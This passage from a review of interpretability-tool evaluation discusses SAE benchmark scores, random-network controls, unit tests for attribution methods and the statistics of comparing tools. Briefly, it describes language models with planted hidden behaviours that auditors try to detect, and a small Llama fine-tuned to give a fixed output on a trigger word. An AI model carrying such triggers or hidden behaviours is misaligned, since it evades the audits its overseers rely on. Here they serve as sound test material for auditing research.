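In May 2026, Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, tested whether three of these scores measure what they are supposed to. He used SynthSAEBench, which generates vectors with planted features. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added three degraded SAEs, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most common planted features.

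Chanin built synthetic versions of the tests. A probing task, for example, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present in a vector, or whether two features are present together. SCR used pairs of features that can occur together, and TPP used groups of four siblings from the generator's family trees. He ranked the trained SAEs by each score and compared that ranking with their ranking by mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well latents match the planted directions. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

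| Score | Fewest latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, common and rare features combined (1, 4 or 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing ranks the SAEs reasonably well, but it can't separate good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

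At its usual setting of ten latents, TPP has no relation to the MCC, and its correlation with F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times, is −0.69. TPP also failed a control in which Chanin included groups of rare features that the SAEs were not expected to represent, because the SAEs had too few latents for all the features. TPP's scores correlated more strongly with the MCC on these groups (0.42 to 0.75) than on the groups that the SAEs should represent.

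When SCR is computed with 500 latents, better SAEs tend to get lower scores. With ten latents, its usual setting, the ranking is roughly right, but the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin advises against both TPP and SCR. The evidence is weakest against SCR with ten latents, because its correlation is about as high as that of sparse probing in several settings. He repeated the tests on three variants of the generator, with five trained SAEs for each. SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, which he counts as a failure. But sparse probing with 16 latents ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 on the same variants, and he attributes the 0.00 to an irregularity in the data. Neither range is strong evidence, because there were only five SAEs per variant.

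### Checking the results on Gemma

Chanin also tested the scores on Gemma-2-2b, where he could include RAVEL and automated interpretability. Neither works on synthetic vectors, because RAVEL needs a language model to intervene on and automated interpretability needs text.

He first followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 50 or more ablated latents, TPP fell during training for all four. SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting. A falling score alone is ambiguous, because an SAE could become better at reconstruction and worse at separating concepts. That explanation is less plausible for SCR with many latents, because it also ranked SAEs backwards on synthetic data, where their true quality was known. TPP with many latents correlated positively with the MCC there but negatively with F1, so the evidence on TPP is less clear.

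Running each test five times on the same SAE showed how large a difference in scores could be due to chance. The most stable scores were RAVEL's main score and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. A gap of 0.008 between two SAEs is meaningful on sae-probes with five latents, but TPP with 50 latents requires a gap of 0.083, which is nearly as large as the TPP score itself (0.094).

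Designers often have to choose between similar SAEs, which is harder. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measurements showed differences between the variants that were distinguishable from chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were two settings of sae-probes and RAVEL's main score. With only one training run per variant, a choice based on most of the other scores would have been largely luck.

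The degraded SAEs exposed a different fault. Shuffling the decoder of a Gemma SAE assigns each latent the wrong direction, which makes the SAE useless for interventions. The table compares the shuffled SAE with the original and with a random-weight SAE that has the same number of active latents.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
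| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores use only the encoder, so they can't detect the damage. SCR and TPP can, although they rank trained SAEs poorly. Researchers should therefore test a score against several kinds of control, and those who plan to steer a model with an SAE need at least one score that depends on the decoder.

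Researchers can thus check a measurement used on language models by trying it on synthetic data, where they can calculate true quality. As with tests of tools, a failure is more informative than a pass. Chanin's results come from one family of generators and mainly one language model, so they are better grounds for rejecting a score than for certifying one. Researchers can also check measurements of faithfulness on networks with known circuits, as Geng and colleagues did.

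### Language models with random weights

Researchers can also use an ordinary language model as a control by randomising its parameters, which erases what it learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Unlike in Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, the randomised part was the language model, and the SAEs were fully trained.

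Heap and colleagues made two of the versions by replacing trained weight matrices with random ones that each had the same mean and variance as the original. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. A third version was Pythia's own checkpoint from before training. As a negative control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector at every token, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

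A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activate each latent. On the larger models, its judgements were about as accurate for the randomised versions as for the trained one, while the negative control stayed near chance. Reconstruction was also similar. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider on the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

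A random network can produce latents that are easy to describe because it still receives meaningful text. The word "river" enters as the same vector each time, and random layers transform it without necessarily mixing it with other words. An SAE can then learn a latent for "river", and the description "fires on the word river" perfectly predicts when that latent fires. Heap and colleagues showed with toy data that random layers can preserve this sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they leave open whether preserving or strengthening matters more in language models.

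Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the latents there represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. The measure is useful only alongside other scores, because it does not test abstraction directly and the negative control had a high spread although its latents meant nothing.

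Heap and colleagues show that a high interpretability score can reflect the text instead of anything the model learned, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They recommend running a randomised network as a routine baseline, and the choice of randomisation matters. The versions with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than the checkpoint from before training did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. A tool that beats only the untrained checkpoint may therefore be detecting larger weights.

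This control doesn't work for every score. A random network can't do the Mary-and-John task, so its preference for the right name is close to zero with or without a circuit. The faithfulness formula then divides by a number close to zero, and Seth and colleagues' software marks such results as invalid. For circuit-finding tools, random circuits in the trained model are the more useful baseline.

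## Putting the collection together and reading its results

A research group can rarely test a new tool on every kind of test model at once. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest developing designs on synthetic data and then checking the promising ones on language models. The same order, from least to most compute, works for other tools, with more stages in between. The running example below is an imaginary SAE design, the "new variant", with invented scores.

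### Writing down the claim

The group first writes down what the tool should do, which baseline it should beat, and what it assumes. Suppose the new variant is designed to prevent absorption, in which a latent for "animal" stays off because a latent for "dog" activates instead. The group could claim that the variant's latents detect their features with a higher F1 than those of a BatchTopK SAE with the same width and number of active latents. This claim can be tested, whereas "it finds better features" is too vague to test. The group also decides in advance how large a gain in F1 would matter, say 0.03.

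The new variant relies on four assumptions:

- Features are fixed directions, and only a few are active at once.
- The SAE has a latent for every feature.
- A feature has roughly the same strength whenever it fires.
- The activations have no large constant offset.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

The first test should be the quickest one that satisfies all the tool's assumptions. For an SAE, this is a test on synthetic vectors with no more features than latents. If an SAE variant fails this test, the most likely explanations are a bug or a bad idea, and the group has lost only an afternoon of work.

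The group then breaks one assumption at a time and leaves the others in place. If it broke several at once and the score fell, it wouldn't know which one caused the drop. The table shows invented F1 scores, averaged over five training runs.

| Change to the synthetic vectors | BatchTopK | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Four times as many features as latents | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Widely varying strengths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
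| Large constant offset | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The variant keeps its advantage when the SAE is too narrow, loses it when strengths vary, and does much worse than BatchTopK when there is an offset. The group can now subtract the average activation before training, and measure how much strengths vary in real models before making claims about those models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 15 to 20 minutes per SAE on one H100 GPU for their standard setup. At that rate, these 40 SAEs would take 10 to 13 hours.

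It helps to record more than one score, because one can improve while another gets worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made features' firing strengths more variable, every SAE design matched the planted directions better but had a lower F1. They think strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to detect amid interference from other features.

### Tests packaged as small units

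*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of software unit tests, each of which checks one small function, to attribution methods. Each unit pairs a generator of artificial data with a network that shows one kind of behaviour, and comes with a default score. There are seven kinds of unit for tables of numbers, two for images and one for text, and other researchers can add their own. For the tables, the paper provides networks with weights set by hand, along with trained networks for comparison.

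In the "conflict" unit, one input cancels the effect of another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a patient's normal temperature uninformative. In the "zero input" unit, a value of zero matters, as it does for heart rate. The table gives the errors of five methods on the hand-set networks. Only errors in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Zero input | Logical OR |
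|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Input × gradient fails the zero-input unit because multiplying the gradient by an input of zero always gives zero. An average over the units would hide this kind of failure and its cause.

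One unit also exposed a problem in Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods. Some of the unit's inputs add the same amount to the logit of every class, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a good method should attribute nothing to them. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those from a reference input, had an error of 62.9 on the hand-set network. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step, which Captum applies in a different place from the one the original DeepLIFT paper recommends. Moving the step to the recommended place reduced the error to zero. On trained networks, the uncorrected code had an error of only 0.002, so anyone testing only trained networks would probably have missed the problem.

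Hand-set networks can also make a method look worse than it is. In the conflict unit, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-set networks to 0.060 on trained ones, about the same as Shapley value sampling (0.068). Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients drop to zero. The trained networks also made mistakes, so their answer key is less certain. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-set networks may not carry over to real ones.

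A group testing an SAE could build units the same way, with one each for absorption, varying strengths and constant offsets. Anyone who later changes the code could rerun them all overnight.

### Moving to trained networks

The new variant, now with the average activation subtracted, goes on to four more settings:

1. On semi-synthetic transformers, the group checks whether a single latent tracks each program variable, after confirming with a probe and an intervention that the variable has a direction.
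2. On vision classifiers trained to use known cues, it checks whether ablating one latent stops the network from using a cue.
3. On language models with planted behaviours, it gives an investigator the SAE and counts how often the investigator finds the behaviour. The models should cover several training methods, because the method can change what tools find.
4. On an ordinary language model, it computes indirect scores.

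The compute needed rises unevenly from synthetic data to full-scale language models. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours on one RTX A6000 GPU to train a semi-synthetic transformer, but other groups can now download the trained models. Chanin needed about three hours on an H100 to train one SAE on Gemma-2-2b with 300 million tokens, and 12 hours with 1.5 billion.

Scoring an SAE can take as much computing time as training it. Karvonen and colleagues state that all the SAEBench tests take about 65 minutes per SAE on an RTX 3090, after a one-time setup, but the times they list for each test add up to 110 minutes. The lower figure probably leaves out RAVEL, which they list at 45 minutes. Scoring takes longer on larger language models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that six kinds of test took 54 minutes per SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 138 minutes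 on Gemma-2-9B, using two A800 GPUs. Chanin scored his SAEs at many points during training. The scoring took 500 to 650 GPU hours, and the training took about 84. A group with a fixed budget should therefore decide early which scores it needs.

### Controls in every setting

Every setting needs a control that should do badly, one that should do well, and a simple alternative to the tool. For an SAE, these could be:

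| Setting | Should do badly | Should do well | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vectors | SAE with a shuffled decoder | The planted features themselves | Principal components |
| Semi-synthetic transformers | SAE trained on a randomised network | Directions confirmed by intervention | Single neurons |
| Vision classifiers | Ablating a random latent | Removing the cue from the picture | Single channels |
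| Planted behaviours | The original model, without the behaviour | An investigator given a description of the behaviour | Chat alone, with the same budget |
| Ordinary language models | SAE with a random component | Probes trained with labels | Single neurons |

If a control gives the wrong result, the group has to fix the test before interpreting the tool's score. For example, an investigator who can't name the planted behaviour even after reading a description of it will not be able to name it with an SAE either.

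### What each pattern of results allows

The new variant gets these invented scores:

| Setting | Score | Control or alternative | BatchTopK | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vectors | F1 with planted features | 0.10 (shuffled decoder) | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Semi-synthetic transformers | Variables with a matching latent | 8% (randomised network) | 61% | 70% |
| Vision classifiers | Cues removed by ablating one latent | 2% (random latent) | 40% | 47% |
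| Planted behaviours | Audits that find the behaviour | 35% (chat alone) | 34% | 36% |
| Ordinary language model | Probing accuracy with five latents | 0.745 (random weights) | 0.800 | 0.806 |

The group can claim that the variant recovers known features, variables and cues better than BatchTopK, but there is no good evidence of a gain on language models. With 200 audits per tool, the standard error of the difference between two success rates would be almost five percentage points, so a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. The group should also score the SAE's output without the investigator before concluding that the variant is useless for audits.

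Other patterns would lead to different conclusions:

| Pattern | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Fails on vectors that satisfy its assumptions, although the planted features score fully | The design or the code is faulty, and larger tests can wait |
| Fails only after one assumption is broken | The tool needs that assumption, so the group should check whether real activations satisfy it |
| Works on vectors but not on semi-synthetic transformers | The networks' activations have some property that the vectors lack |
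| Fails wherever the answer is known but scores well on the ordinary model | The indirect score probably rewards something other than finding features |
| Works in all five settings | The claim holds for these kinds of model, and the tool is worth trying on new ones |

### Thirteen wins out of sixteen

Suppose the group used 16 semi-synthetic transformers, and the new variant beat BatchTopK on 13 of them. A sign test calculates how often a result at least this lopsided would occur if each tool were equally likely to win on each model. There are 560 ways to win exactly 13 of 16, 120 ways to win 14, 16 ways to win 15 and one way to win all 16. The two-sided p-value, which also counts equally lopsided losses, is

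*p* = 2 × (560 + 120 + 16 + 1)/2¹⁶ ≈ 0.02.

This is correct only if the 16 results are independent. Suppose the models come from four programs, each trained with four random seeds, and the variant wins on all 12 models from three programs but on only one of the four from the last. If models of the same program behave almost identically across seeds, the results amount to three wins and one loss, and *p* is 0.63. Even four wins out of four would give 0.13. At least six independent wins without a loss are needed to get below 0.05.

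Models with different programs can still be made in the same way. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, on programs written by GPT-4. ACDC clearly outperformed node-level subnetwork probing on them, which is strong evidence about models of this kind. The result doesn't show how the two tools compare on networks made differently, and neither would testing 16 more models made like these.

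Shared causes reduce the amount of evidence that a set of results provides. If every pair of *n* results has correlation ρ, a standard formula shows that their average is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent results. With a correlation of 0.2, the average result from 16 models is only as precise as the average of 4 independent results.

The sign test also ignores the size of each win, so the group should report the differences as well. For a score that varies from run to run with standard deviation *s*, Chanin derives the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs as

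*t* × *s* × √(2/*S*),

where *S* is the number of times each SAE is scored and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. If each SAE is scored once and *s* comes from five earlier repeats, this is about 3.9*s*, or 0.008 for the probing score in the example. The new variant's lead of 0.006 is therefore not reliable. With three scorings of each SAE, the formula gives about 2.3*s*, though Chanin's text says 1.6*s*. The lead would then exceed the threshold of about 0.005.

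Training each design once would only show that one trained SAE beats another. Training the same designs again can change which one wins. On several scores, a different Matryoshka variant did best with each of Chanin's three seeds. The group should train each design several times before making a claim about it.

### Results by setting, and whether rankings carry over

The new variant's average gain over the five settings is 0.05, but this number is nearly meaningless because the average combines F1 scores with percentages, and almost all of the gain comes from settings without a language model. The group should publish one row per setting, with the number of independent models, the size of the difference, its uncertainty and the controls, because a reader who wants to audit a language model needs the results for language models.

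Separate results also make it possible to test whether cheap settings predict expensive ones. The group ranks several tools in two settings and computes Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*k*(*k*² − 1)),

where *k* is the number of tools and *d* is the difference between a tool's two ranks. Suppose five SAE designs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on synthetic vectors and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 on a language model. Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, which looks impressive. But of the 120 possible orders, eight agree with the first ranking at least this well, so the two-sided p-value is 0.13. Five tools are too few unless their rankings agree perfectly.

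Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appears, and made a second version that does so more reliably. Five attribution methods ranked in the same order on both, which would happen by chance once in 120 times, but their scores were very different. Feature ablation, which removes one word at a time, put all of the importance on the trigger in the more reliable version but only 8% in the other. The two versions are also so similar that the matching order is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on other language models.

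Including very bad or perfect tools makes the agreement between scores look better than it is. On one variant of the synthetic data, Chanin found a correlation of 0.68 between sparse probing and the match with the planted features when he included three degraded SAEs and a perfect one, but zero among the five trained SAEs alone. Such controls therefore don't belong in this calculation. The tools should also be about as similar to each other as the ones people will have to choose between. On Gemma, the rankings from different indirect scores had an average correlation of 0.44 for four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for four similar ones.

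The most convincing check is to write down the order predicted by the cheap setting before running the expensive one.

### Models for the final test

A group that tries many versions of a tool on the same models will eventually find one that does well by luck. If 20 useless variants each had an even chance of beating BatchTopK on any given model, the chance that at least one would win on 13 or more of 16 independent models is 19%. With 50 variants, it is 41%.

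The group should therefore set some models aside at the start and test only the final version of the tool on them. These should include all the models from at least one recipe, because unseen models from a recipe used in development don't show whether the tool works on other recipes. Once the group has looked at the results and changed the tool, those models are no longer unseen.

Gupta and colleagues published their models' weights with the correct circuits, the code and a structured file of training details. A common format for all five settings would let other groups run a new tool without writing a separate program for each. Every model's entry should contain:

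- the exact question, and every answer that counts as correct
- the evidence that the answer is true of the trained model, such as results of interventions or how often it shows the planted behaviour
- the base model, data, random seeds and training settings
- the scoring code and the controls' results
- a version number and a list of known faults

Publishing the answers makes mistakes in them easier to find, but it also lets developers tune their tools to the test, and language models may learn the answers from the web. A reasonable compromise is to publish the development models in full and keep the final ones on a server that returns only scores.

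### Whether benchmarks can replace scientific care

Not everyone expects such a collection to do for interpretability what benchmarks have done for other AI research. In an online exchange, one researcher argued that people who work on AI capabilities can get by with weak statistics because public benchmarks eliminate bad ideas. Interpretability has no such filter, and methods such as heat maps and SAEs became popular before anyone showed that many of the resulting insights were noise or held only in selected cases. Researchers should therefore ask where they could be fooling themselves and design a test that would reveal it.

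One of the makers of InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues' collection, replied that the field could require every method to recover a known answer, as the microprocessor study had proposed. Researchers would then only have to build a sufficiently realistic test model, instead of thinking of every possible source of error. He thought a better version of InterpBench could lead to progress.

The first researcher agreed that this was a good direction, but pointed out that it is hard to train a model realistically and also know for certain which algorithm it uses. A higher score on InterpBench is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a higher score on a test of general knowledge.

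The two positions are compatible, and the record so far supports both. A benchmark can replace some of the judgement about a tool, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark is sound. Testing tools against known answers has exposed faults that careful people had missed, including the one in Captum. But several benchmarks had faults of their own, which other researchers found only with extra controls.

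### Tiny models or large ones

Researchers also disagree about where effort should go. ARC argues that the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models and too much on partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to understand these networks first. Nobody can yet explain one that has 432 parameters.

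The opposing view, often called pragmatic interpretability, is that researchers should measure progress by results on tasks that matter for safety. Its supporters can point out that a tool may help an auditor without explaining the whole network. Some critics also blame toy problems and hand-picked tasks for the field's slow progress. Defenders of toy problems answer that these problems take few resources, isolate one difficulty at a time and give immature methods a chance to develop.

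An online essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that practical tests compare interpretability tools with black-box methods, which avoid the extra work of reading a network's internals. Interpretability work then survives only if it beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. The essay's example is tools that describe activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the descriptions may include thoughts that the model being studied never had.

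ARC's argument is strong if the goal is complete understanding, but weaker if the goal is to find one hidden behaviour. In *Pando*, gradient methods helped to identify the relevant fields without explaining the rest of the network. The essay identifies a real drawback of judging young methods by their immediate usefulness. But an auditor who can get the same answer by asking the model questions has no reason to use a tool that takes more resources, even if it might teach researchers a lot.

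Researchers could test part of this dispute by ranking the same tools by how well they explain small networks and by how much they help in audits. If the rankings agreed, work on small networks would serve both goals; otherwise, research groups would have to choose between them.
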